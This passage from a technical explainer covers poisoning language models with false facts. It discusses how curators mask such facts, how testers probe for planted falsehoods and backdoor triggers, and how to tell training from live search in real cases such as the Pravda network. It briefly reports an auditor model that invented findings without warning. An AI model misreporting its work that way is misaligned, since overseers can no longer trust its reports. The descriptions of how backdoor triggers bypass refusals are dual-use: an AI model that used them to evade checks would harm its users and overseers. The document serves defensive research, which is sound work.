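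The model still reads the excluded tokens as context for what follows, but it is not trained to produce them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on profiles of invented authors and excluded the authors' names from the loss. The model then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, excluding toxic sentences from the loss made a model better at recognising toxic text without making it much more likely to write any.

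They did not test false claims, but *Negation Neglect* has one encouraging result. When Mayne and colleagues excluded words related to dentistry from the loss, the share of answers that described Brennan Holloway as a dentist fell from 7% to 1.6%. In a debunking about the bridge, a curator could exclude 1931 and any quotations from the false story. Finding every passage that carries the error is difficult, though. If the page also says that the bridge opened long after the First World War, a model could learn the wrong period without being trained to produce 1931.

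Some fact-checks quote so much of the false story that neither rewriting nor excluding words is practical. Others reach no clear verdict, so the curator has no correct fact to replace the claim with. It would be safer to leave such pages out of training and make them available through retrieval with their labels attached, because a warning affects a model much more in the prompt than in its training text.

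## Testing a trained model for planted falsehoods

After training, a tester can check whether a model picked up a false statement despite the curator's efforts. A tester who suspects a particular falsehood, such as the wrong opening year for the bridge, tests for it in increasingly indirect ways. The table lists these tests from shallow to deep. A model passes the first six if it responds as though the bridge opened in 1913. The last test is for a model that has already answered 1931, and the model passes if it drops that date.

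| Test | Example | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | When did the bridge open? | The model can produce the true year | Another wording may bring out 1931 |
| Paraphrases | How old is the bridge? | The answer does not depend on one wording | 1931 may be almost as probable as 1913 |
| Answer probabilities | Is 1913 more probable than 1931 after "The bridge opened in"? | The true year ranks above the false one | The model may still write 1931 |
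| Implications | Could soldiers have marched across it in 1916? | The model gets this consequence right | It may get others wrong |
| Open-ended writing | Write a short history of the valley | The false date did not come up in this text | It may come up in the next one |
| Decisions | Which of these eight photographs could show the bridge in 1920? | This choice came out right | Other choices may use the date differently |
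| Challenge | A 1920 map shows the bridge. Is 1931 right? | The model drops the date when someone objects | Most users will not object |

### Asking for the fact

Direct questions are easy to ask, but the result depends heavily on how the tester words them and scores the answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained three models on 128 false statements about each of 12 capital cities, then asked one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to name each capital. At first they counted an answer as false only if it consisted of the false city and nothing else, and the model gave one false answer out of 12. When they also counted full sentences that named the false capital, the count for the same answers rose to six. When they asked for a one-sentence statement instead of a city, the model gave 11 false answers.

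A Qwen model showed the opposite pattern. It named the false city for 11 of the 12 countries but described all 12 capitals correctly in a sentence. No single wording is the strictest, so a tester should use several and read the answers instead of searching them for an exact string.

Comparing probabilities avoids the problem of scoring free text. For a question $q$ and a possible answer $a$ with $|a|$ tokens, Tian and Rizoiu take the average log probability per token, so that a long city name is not at a disadvantage:

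$$\bar{L}(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{k=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_k \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

They then calculate how strongly the model prefers the false answer to the true one:

$$r = \frac{\exp \bar{L}(\text{false} \mid q)}{\exp \bar{L}(\text{true} \mid q) + \exp \bar{L}(\text{false} \mid q)}$$

The model fails if $r$ is above one half. Suppose it gives 1913 a probability of 3% and 1931 a probability of 2%, each as a single token. Then $r$ is 0.4 and the model passes, although it gives the remaining 95% of the probability to other continuations.

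A pass or fail also doesn't show how close the result was. In one experiment, a small Qwen model trained on false statements still passed on some facts about capitals. For these facts, a clean model gave the true capital, on average, about 100 million times the per-token probability of the false one, while the poisoned model gave it only about 1.2 times. A tester who recorded this ratio and compared it with a clean model's would notice the change.

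A model can give a false answer even when the true one has a clearly higher score. The Llama model made 17 false assertions about capitals, 10 of them in response to questions where the true capital scored higher. None of the three models gave the true capital when the false one scored higher, so in these runs the probabilities understated the problem. However, each model was trained only once.

### Implications and open-ended writing

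Asking about a consequence of a planted falsehood tests whether the model applies what it learned. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and set it practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one. It skipped ambiguous responses, so the resulting rates cover only responses that clearly fitted one of the two.

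A poisoned model may pass a test for a planted falsehood because it can reach the answer without using the false fact. Tian and Rizoiu asked models for the currency used in a country's capital. A model trained to believe that Berlin was the capital of Chile answered "Chilean peso" when asked only for the currency. When asked to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 questions to three poisoned models, the false city's currency or continent appeared in 63 answers when the model named the capital first and in one when it didn't. A tester should therefore ask for both the intermediate steps and the conclusion.

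Open-ended writing can expose parts of a false story that no one thought to ask about. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested all 183 for arson.

Researchers trained one copy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on misleading posts, a second on corrected versions of the posts, and a third on neutral text. The misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers repeated the training three times and each time asked each copy for 12 short pieces, including summaries, opinions and public briefings. After training on the misleading posts, the model falsely asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for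 arson, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 false assertions came in response to the ten prompts that did not mention arson. The number of false assertions after the misleading posts varied a good deal between training runs, with five, two and eight.

Only seven of the 15 answers that told the false story gave the planted number of arrests, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a tester who searched the answers for 183 would have missed eight of the 15.

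To find out whether the number or the wording in the posts caused the false answers, Tian and Rizoiu varied each separately and collected 12 answers for each version. Passages that reported "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in seven of the 12 answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in eight when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges correctly led to none, although five answers repeated the number. These are small samples of one story, but they suggest that a tester should break a suspect text into claims and score each one. For example, a model trained on the false pages about the bridge might fail to reproduce the year 1931 but still write that the valley relied on its ferry throughout the First World War.

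### Decisions that depend on the fact

People often use a model's answers to make decisions, so Tian and Rizoiu also measured how often a false fact leads to a wrong choice. They trained eight models further on statements about capitals. For 11 target countries, they trained a poisoned version of each model on 1,000 additional statements naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France, and a clean version on the same number naming the true one.

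The models then played a game called "Guess the Capital". A board shows eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four named cities. A program then picks the card that best fits the seven answers. Since the program never changes, a different choice on the same board can only come from different answers.

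| Model | False capital preferred in direct probes | False card chosen, clean to poisoned | True card chosen, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% to 21.3% | 56.5% to 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% to 5.6% | 88.7% to 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% to 4.9% | 91.4% to 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% to 6.8% | 84.7% to 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% to 2.8% | 95.8% to 88.4% |
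| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% to 13.4% | 88.1% to 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% to 2.7% | 99.4% to 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% to 6.4% | 84.2% to 78.9% |

The poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct probes. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the clean models did.

The game's design explains part of this gap. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, which lets the program correct one wrong answer. The false card can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or two with a tie-break. On a single such question, the smallest poisoned model's answer favoured the false capital 42.4% of the time. If its four answers were independent, three or more would favour the false capital in about 21% of games. So the change from a direct probe to a yes-or-no question reduced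 the effect by more than half, and the program's error correction, which a decision based on one answer would lack, roughly halved it again.

False statements also made up about 35% of the training tokens, an extreme exposure, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would act on a few wrong web pages. They are better evidence that a direct probe cannot predict how often a model will act on a false fact.

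A model can also pass a direct probe on a fact and still act on the falsehood. With half as many added statements, two of the models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a tester using direct probes would have passed those facts. But the same facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model moved from the true card to the false one, which means they damaged its decisions about as much as the facts that failed the probe. In the larger model, they accounted for 12 of 18 such games.

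Counting only the planted answer misses some of the damage. The poisoned Gemma model chose the true card 26.4 points less often than its clean counterpart, but the false card only 10.3 points more often. In most of the other errors, it chose a third city. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the card that best fits all of them together may be Madrid. Likewise, a tester looking for decisions based on 1931 could miss a model that is inconsistent between the two years and bases its decision on 1920.

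### How deeply a model holds a falsehood

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They judge it by whether the model uses the claim indirectly, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and how it represents the claim internally.

The study compared three ways of implanting a claim. When the claim came from a persuasive instruction in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The second method, AlphaEdit, directly alters the parameters that link a subject to a fact. It did badly on all the tests, often changing one aspect of a claim but not what follows from it. The third method, training on synthetic documents, is the closest to poisoning a corpus, and models trained this way usually passed all three kinds of test.

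When Slocum and colleagues made the documents less varied without changing their number, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it applied the false claim much less in other contexts. Two models could therefore repeat a falsehood equally often when asked about it directly, even if only one of them would act on it elsewhere.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to plant, but even they could pass some of the tests. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More plausible claims, such as invented details of recent events, usually survived every challenge. Telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles lowered its support for the claims only slightly. It usually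 defended them in four-turn debates with another model that pointed out contradictions.

Giving a model more time to think didn't consistently reduce false answers either. Slocum and colleagues tested this by letting a Qwen reasoning model with 32 billion parameters think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case it noted that recipes commonly recommend 350°F, then settled on 450°F anyway. It switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had given the model little practice in questioning what it already believed, so later models may do better. For now, asking a model to double-check the opening year is not a reliable way to find out whether it learned the wrong one.

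The researchers also tested the models with truth probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. A standard probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model and trained a stricter probe to separate them, always testing it on claims left out of its training. It detected most of the false claims but missed every one about events after the model's original training data, and three of five about earlier events. A false but plausible date for an obscure bridge is more like the claims it missed than like a false law of gravity.

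### Effects on other statements

Training on a falsehood can change how a model represents statements that the falsehood does not mention. In a small experiment with two Llama 3 models, a researcher trained them on wrong baking instructions, an invented dwarf planet, or the claim that the results of calculations depend on where one is. A truth probe then scored 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's average internal activity on true and on false statements:

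$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

A statement scores near 1 if the activity it produces in the model lies towards the true end of this direction, and near 0 if towards the false end. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements was 0.88 before the extra training. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the false claims. Training on ordinary conversations barely changed it.

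The falsehoods may not have caused all of this, because training on mathematics problems also lowered the gap to 0.75. An unfamiliar kind of text seems enough to disturb the probe. The experiment also measured the models' internal activity and did not check whether they gave more wrong answers to ordinary questions.

The researcher also tested statements that would be more likely to be true if the false claims were. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet, schools would probably have updated their science lessons. In the smaller model, the average score of these statements rose for all three claims. In the larger model, it rose clearly for one claim and fell slightly for the other two. With only 20 statements per group, this is weak evidence about the effect of model size, but it is a reason to test related facts. For the bridge, these might include when the ferry closed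 and who the engineer was.

### Why the tester needs a clean model

Any further training changes a model, whether or not the new text is true. Comparing a poisoned model with the original therefore mixes the effect of the falsehood with the effect of the extra training. Tian and Rizoiu separate the two with a matched clean control, a copy of the same model trained in the same way on true statements in place of the false ones. With $A_0$, $A_C$ and $A_P$ for the accuracy of the original, clean and poisoned models on some test, the total change is:

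$$A_P - A_0 = \underbrace{(A_C - A_0)}_{\text{extra training}} + \underbrace{(A_P - A_C)}_{\text{false content}}$$

On MMLU, a broad exam with 14,042 questions, a model trained to say that Spain's capital is Beijing scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model. A control model trained on the correct answer, Madrid, lost 4.08 points, and the 0.31-point difference between the two could easily be chance. A model taught that the spleen is on the right side of the body lost 8.0 points, but the false content accounted for only 0.2 of them.

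Without a control, a tester could mistake ordinary training damage for poisoning. One Llama model trained only on true statements answered every factual question correctly but responded to all 768 decision prompts by repeating the same passage. A tester who saw this only in a poisoned model could easily have blamed the falsehood.

The bushfire experiment has a similar case. Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires and checked whether each reply fell on the right side of two thresholds, 50 and 100. As training went on, the models trained on the misleading posts went from answering 183 in 22 of 48 replies to answering it in three. But their wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86, mostly because they now answered 133 instead. Models trained on neutral text also tended towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions, so the posts can account for only part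 of the 86.

Two clean models will also disagree with each other, because training involves chance. Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained a second clean model, $B$, alongside the first, $A$, and the poisoned one, $P$. If $T(X, Y)$ is the share of games in which model $X$ chooses the true card and model $Y$ the false one, the excess due to poisoning is:

$$T(A, P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[T(A, B) + T(B, A)\bigr]$$

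For the smallest model this came to 8.9 percentage points.

A hospital that has trained an existing model on its own documents could afford such a control. It would train another copy of the existing model on the same documents, with the suspect ones corrected or replaced by the same amount of other text. A company that pretrains one very large model usually can't afford to train a second, and would have to use smaller models trained on samples of the corpus with and without the suspect source.

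### When nobody knows what was planted

An auditor who suspects poisoning but doesn't know its subject faces a much larger search than a tester who knows which fact to ask about. If a model has learned ten million facts and one of them is a planted falsehood, 10,000 questions chosen at random have a 0.1% chance of including it. The model will also get many obscure questions wrong because it hasn't learned the answers. If it misses 30% of the 10,000, the auditor has 3,000 wrong answers to trace, and usually none of them was planted. Asking each question several times would help a little, since guesses tend to vary and learned falsehoods tend not to, but an honest error that many websites copied would be just as stable.

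An auditor can ask a model whether it has any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that this question often revealed the implanted claim. They attribute this to their synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. Models also mentioned the claim about equally often whether they were looking for something true or something false in their recent training, so the question detects a prominent subject, not a falsehood. Adding ordinary web text to the training made this method much less effective, and a web page that gives 1931 as a plain fact would not contain words expressing surprise.

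*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives error rates for an automated auditor, a language model with tools that looks for signs of malicious fine-tuning. The auditor was set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless models. When it could only question the model, it detected 1.4% of the attacks, barely more than chance. It detected 23.1% with access to the training data alone, and 56.2% with every tool, including benchmarks and the ability to run code. Even at the 56.2% rate, if one in 1,000 fine-tuned models were malicious, only about 5% of the alarms would be correct. The attacks were meant to make models harmful, and they probably leave clearer signs than one wrong date would.

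An auditor with a copy of the model from before the suspect training can compare the two internally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and averages the difference in their internal activity at each of the first five tokens. With $h_{i,j}$ for the activity at token $j$ of text $i$, and $n$ texts, this is:

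$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\bigr)$$

The method then translates the difference into the words it most resembles, and adds it to the model's activity to exaggerate what the training changed. The researchers tried this on 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts. Compared with an automated auditor that could only chat with the models, one that also had these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

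In one example, the auditor worked out that a model had been trained on technical baking instructions, but did not report that the instructions were false. Knowing the topic would still be very useful, because it reduces millions of possible questions to a few hundred about baking. But the traces mostly disappeared when the training also included ordinary pretraining text. A falsehood planted in a web corpus is surrounded by such text from the start, and there is no earlier model to compare with. The method is better suited to checking a batch of specialised documents from an outside supplier.

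An auditor can also let the model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it recites some of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor connected to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. A new scoring method ranked that sample second, between a string of digits and a line of arithmetic, so an auditor reading the top three would have had to guess which one mattered. The sample pointed to the right subject but wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

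Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a much larger scale in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The defender must find the trigger for a known behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, with access to the model's weights but no training data or clean model.

The researchers' most successful method was to insert each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and rank the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. These figures are generous, because the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. A defender could test each token in a model's vocabulary, but testing phrases is much harder, since 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases. Methods that used the model's gradients to search for the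 trigger never found it.

False alarms were common as well. In one model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so its first place in the ranking meant nothing. In another setting the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduced the false alarms with a second measurement, $\sigma_1$, which captures how strongly small changes to a prompt alter the parameters' influence on the behaviour. For each candidate $c$ they computed:

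$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

A planted trigger tends to bypass the model's usual refusal mechanism, which makes this ratio small. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all of the real ones.

None of this carries over easily to a planted falsehood, which has no trigger to find. The closest case in Hughes and colleagues' collection is a set of models trained to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The bias appeared in 55% to 100% of answers about him, depending on the model. They consider this their stealthiest attack, because a defender cannot find it by searching for tokens without already suspecting who the target is. The second measurement would not help with the bridge either, because a refusal is recognisable, but a model writes 1931 the same way it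 writes any other date.

They do report one general warning sign. Some backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on TruthfulQA than matched clean models, even though their average scores on four benchmarks barely changed. But the defender in their scenario has no clean model for comparison, which makes it hard to tell whether a score is unusual. Churina and colleagues found mostly insignificant changes on TruthfulQA after training models on false facts.

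No detector reliably finds an unknown falsehood, so an auditor does better to base questions on what is known about the corpus. Subjects deserve more questions if they appear mainly on pages anyone can edit, or if many new pages about them appeared shortly before a crawl. A language model can write these questions and compare the answers with sources, but someone has to check what it reports. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), researchers planted absurd statements in academic documents and asked a model to find them. When given more documents than it could handle, the model gave no warning and reported plausible absurdities that were not in the documents. An auditor should therefore require the exact answer and the conflicting source for every reported falsehood, and look both up before acting on the report.

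## Telling whether a false answer came from training or from live search

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells users that a bridge opened in 1931. How to fix the error depends on whether the assistant learned the date in training or read it on a web page just before answering. News reports call both "poisoning", and several of the best-known cases involve assistants that search the web before they answer.

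### A procedure for one false answer

A tester can narrow down the source of a false answer in five steps. The third step uses the model's training cutoff, which is the date of the latest text in its training data.

| Step | Result that points to live search | Result that points to training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question with search off | 1931 disappears | 1931 remains |
| Read the cited pages | A cited page gives 1931 | No cited page gives 1931 |
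| Date the false pages | All of them appeared after the training cutoff | Some appeared before it, so training is possible |
| Test earlier and later versions | Versions give 1931 only with search on | 1931 first appears, with search off, in a version trained after the pages went up |
| Search the corpus, if it is open | No page gives 1931 | Many pages give 1931 |

Turning search off is the most informative step. The tester should use a setting that disables it, because a model may search even when the prompt tells it not to. Starting a new chat also helps, because the model can repeat a date it retrieved earlier in the conversation. One reply isn't enough. If a model gives 1931 in 10% of its replies, the tester has a 59% chance of not seeing the error in five tries and a 4% chance in 30.

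If the model still answers 1931 with search off, it may be guessing. The tester can check this by asking when a nonexistent bridge was built. If the model confidently gives a date, it may have made up the real bridge's date too. Getting the same answer every time doesn't rule out a guess, because a model can repeat the same guess.

Citations are weaker evidence of an answer's source than they seem, because an assistant can cite a page that it didn't use or that contradicts its answer. A better test is to turn search off and ask the question twice, first without the cited page and then with its text pasted into the prompt. If the model correctly answers 1913 without the page but answers 1931 with it, the page is enough to cause the error.

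Dates can sometimes rule out training as the source of a false answer, but they can't prove that training was the source. A model can't have learned a false claim from a page published after its training cutoff, though it may have learned it from an older page that the new one copied. The tester should look for the earliest copy of the claim, ideally in a web archive, because a publisher can put any date on a page. Comparing older and newer versions of a model has a similar weakness, because the newer version is often larger, and larger models remember more rare text.

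### How corpus search works

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all of that data, which for one model comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because its developers listed every position in the corpus in advance, in dictionary order of the text that starts there. To find a phrase, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 42 halvings reduce 4.6 trillion entries to one. If the whole phrase isn't in the corpus, the entries next to where it would have been show the longest opening part of the phrase that does appear.

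OLMoTrace does this from every token of the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then estimates how distinctive each match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

$$\prod_{k} p(x_k)$$

Here $p(x_k)$ is the token $x_k$'s share of all training tokens. Long matches with rare words have the lowest products. The tool keeps the matches with the lowest products, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer (23 matches for a 450-token answer). For each match it fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them by how well their words fit the question and answer. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

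The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. When GPT-4o rated the first document for each of 98 answers on a relevance scale from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82. The words "the bridge opened in 1931" would match pages about many other bridges, and ten matching pages chosen at random might not include any about the right bridge. A tester with access to the corpus should search for the bridge's name and check the year each page gives.

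Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with changed names. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. The same would happen if a model had learned 1931 from a travel guide and stated it in different words.

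### Why a matching text does not prove a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the documents caused the answer. A page that gives 1931 may be in the corpus even though the model learned nothing from it, perhaps because the page appeared only once. The model may have learned the date from a differently worded page, guessed it, or found it through live search. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that a model can recall some facts that no matching training document states. The earlier work attributes this to related facts and to the model's general tendency to favour certain answers.

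The direct way to test whether suspect pages caused a false answer is to retrain the model without them and see whether the answer changes. This is rarely practical because it takes so much computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours on such checks, or almost eight months on a single GPU.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on a training document $z$, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and let $g_q$ be the gradient of the loss on the answer $q$. Apart from a constant factor, the estimated influence is:

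$$I(z, q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

A large positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less probable. $H$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers use approximations. The simplest approximation leaves $H$ out and measures only how closely the two gradients align.

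The formula assumes that training ended exactly at a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. It also concerns one document at a time, which is a serious limitation when many pages repeat an error. Suppose forty pages give the false year 1931 and two give the correct year, 1913. By the rough formula for competing statements, the model gives 1931 a probability of 40/42, or 95.2%. Removing one false page lowers this only to 39/41, or 95.1%, even though the forty together cause the error. A tester should therefore estimate the effect of removing all the pages that share an origin.

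Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the documents a model learned from. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the text that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so they could check that the model had learned it from that text. The highest-scoring documents were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern. In earlier work cited in the study, one influence method was worse than a keyword search at finding documents that state a fact, and another, tested on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, put the supporting documents among its top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

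One of their methods, which subtracts a document's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one, would suit the bridge example well. A tester could reverse the subtraction to look for documents that favour 1931 over 1913. Pages that are merely about bridges would then rank lower.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model towards and away from its own answer, then look for the training texts whose loss changes most. They still call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem". For now, attribution scores like these are best used to choose which documents to remove in a retraining test.

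### The false report of Donald Trump's death

Of the six real cases that follow, only one, a scanning error, has tests showing that it affected trained weights. The others may also have affected them, but the main published accounts don't include the tests needed to establish this.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above search results, showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd claims hoping that AI systems will repeat them. They had a running joke that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and one post added that Vance had infected Trump.

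The evidence points strongly to live search. DuckDuckGo says Search Assist scans the web and generates its answers from the pages it cites. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), this answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* dates the WKNA49 article to 7 June, and journalists reported the false answer on 25 June. Eighteen days is far too short for a developer to train a model on the story and release it. DuckDuckGo, which uses other companies' models, fixed the result and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

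Even so, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, labels the case data poisoning. Accounts also differ on how the story reached the answer. Tom's Guide reports that the tool drew on Reddit, but the false article it cited was on WKNA49. The Reddit posts may have mattered mainly because WKNA49 picked up the story.

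The posts could still reach a later model's training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that the group had 46,000 followers in August and quoted a Reddit spokesperson who said the company had taken no action because the group is clearly satire. In training data, the joke would compete with a great deal of other text about the president. To check whether models had learned it, a tester could turn search off and ask models with training cutoffs before and after June 2026 about it.

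### The invented disease bixonimania

In early 2024, a team led by the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, an eye condition it had made up. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The papers also referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity still described the disease as real, according to Futurism.

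The timing suggests that the earliest answers came from live search. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, writes that chatbots were diagnosing people with bixonimania within weeks of the preprints, which leaves little time for training. Copilot and Perplexity were also built around web search. But a developer can train a finished model on new text quite quickly, so timing alone doesn't rule out training.

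Later answers are harder to explain. ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that the condition was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. The change could have come from different search results, a different model version or chance. By then the preprints had been online long enough to enter training data.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the hoax preprints as genuine in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. The preprint server has removed the preprints, but a training corpus may still contain copies.

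A web search for bixonimania now turns up articles about the hoax, so an assistant with search on should recognise the hoax. With search off, a tester could ask an older model, trained after the preprints but before the publicity, about bixonimania and several equally plausible invented diseases that nobody has published anything about. If the model accepted all of them as real, it would probably be accepting whatever name the question contained. If it accepted only bixonimania and consistently gave details from the preprints, that would be good evidence that it had learned the false claim in training.

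### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) concludes that the network is trying to influence AI systems, a tactic others call "LLM grooming".

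The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors, according to The Decoder. That much text for so few readers makes more sense if people are not the main audience. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had reached the same conclusion a month before the audit. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, had also told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of what he hoped to do, but not of who runs the network or what they intend.

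Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the links to support disinformation.

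Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, five concerned very specific claims found in Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known claims that journalists had widely debunked. Fourteen answers to the NewsGuard questions and 20 answers to the very specific ones cited Pravda, but none of the 96 answers about the well-known claims did. They argue that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of questions. They also point out that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on neglected subjects.

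They criticise NewsGuard's audit for not publishing all its prompts, using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers in which chatbots had flagged a claim as disinformation. These differences and the choice of chatbots could each explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. In a smaller test described by UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot also dismissed two of the claims from NewsGuard's audit as false.

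However, the study's 416 answers come from only 13 questions, and 13.5% of Gemini's answers supported false claims. Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, because a flood of false pages should work best where few other pages exist. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. The results are therefore good evidence that most users rarely see Pravda's claims, but weaker evidence about what the network is trying to do.

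Neither study separates false answers learned in training from those found through live search. Alyukov and colleagues told the chatbots to list their sources with links, which encourages a search. NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, included stories from as late as February, which were probably too recent for the models to have learned in training. Stories from 2022 could have come from either training or search. NewsGuard refers to "retrieved data", but Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents the same audit as a case of contaminated training data.

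Pravda's articles are in Common Crawl, but it is unknown whether they changed any model's weights. The most useful test would be to ask models, with search off, about claims that only Pravda has covered, such as the supposed 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and compare versions from before and after the story appeared.

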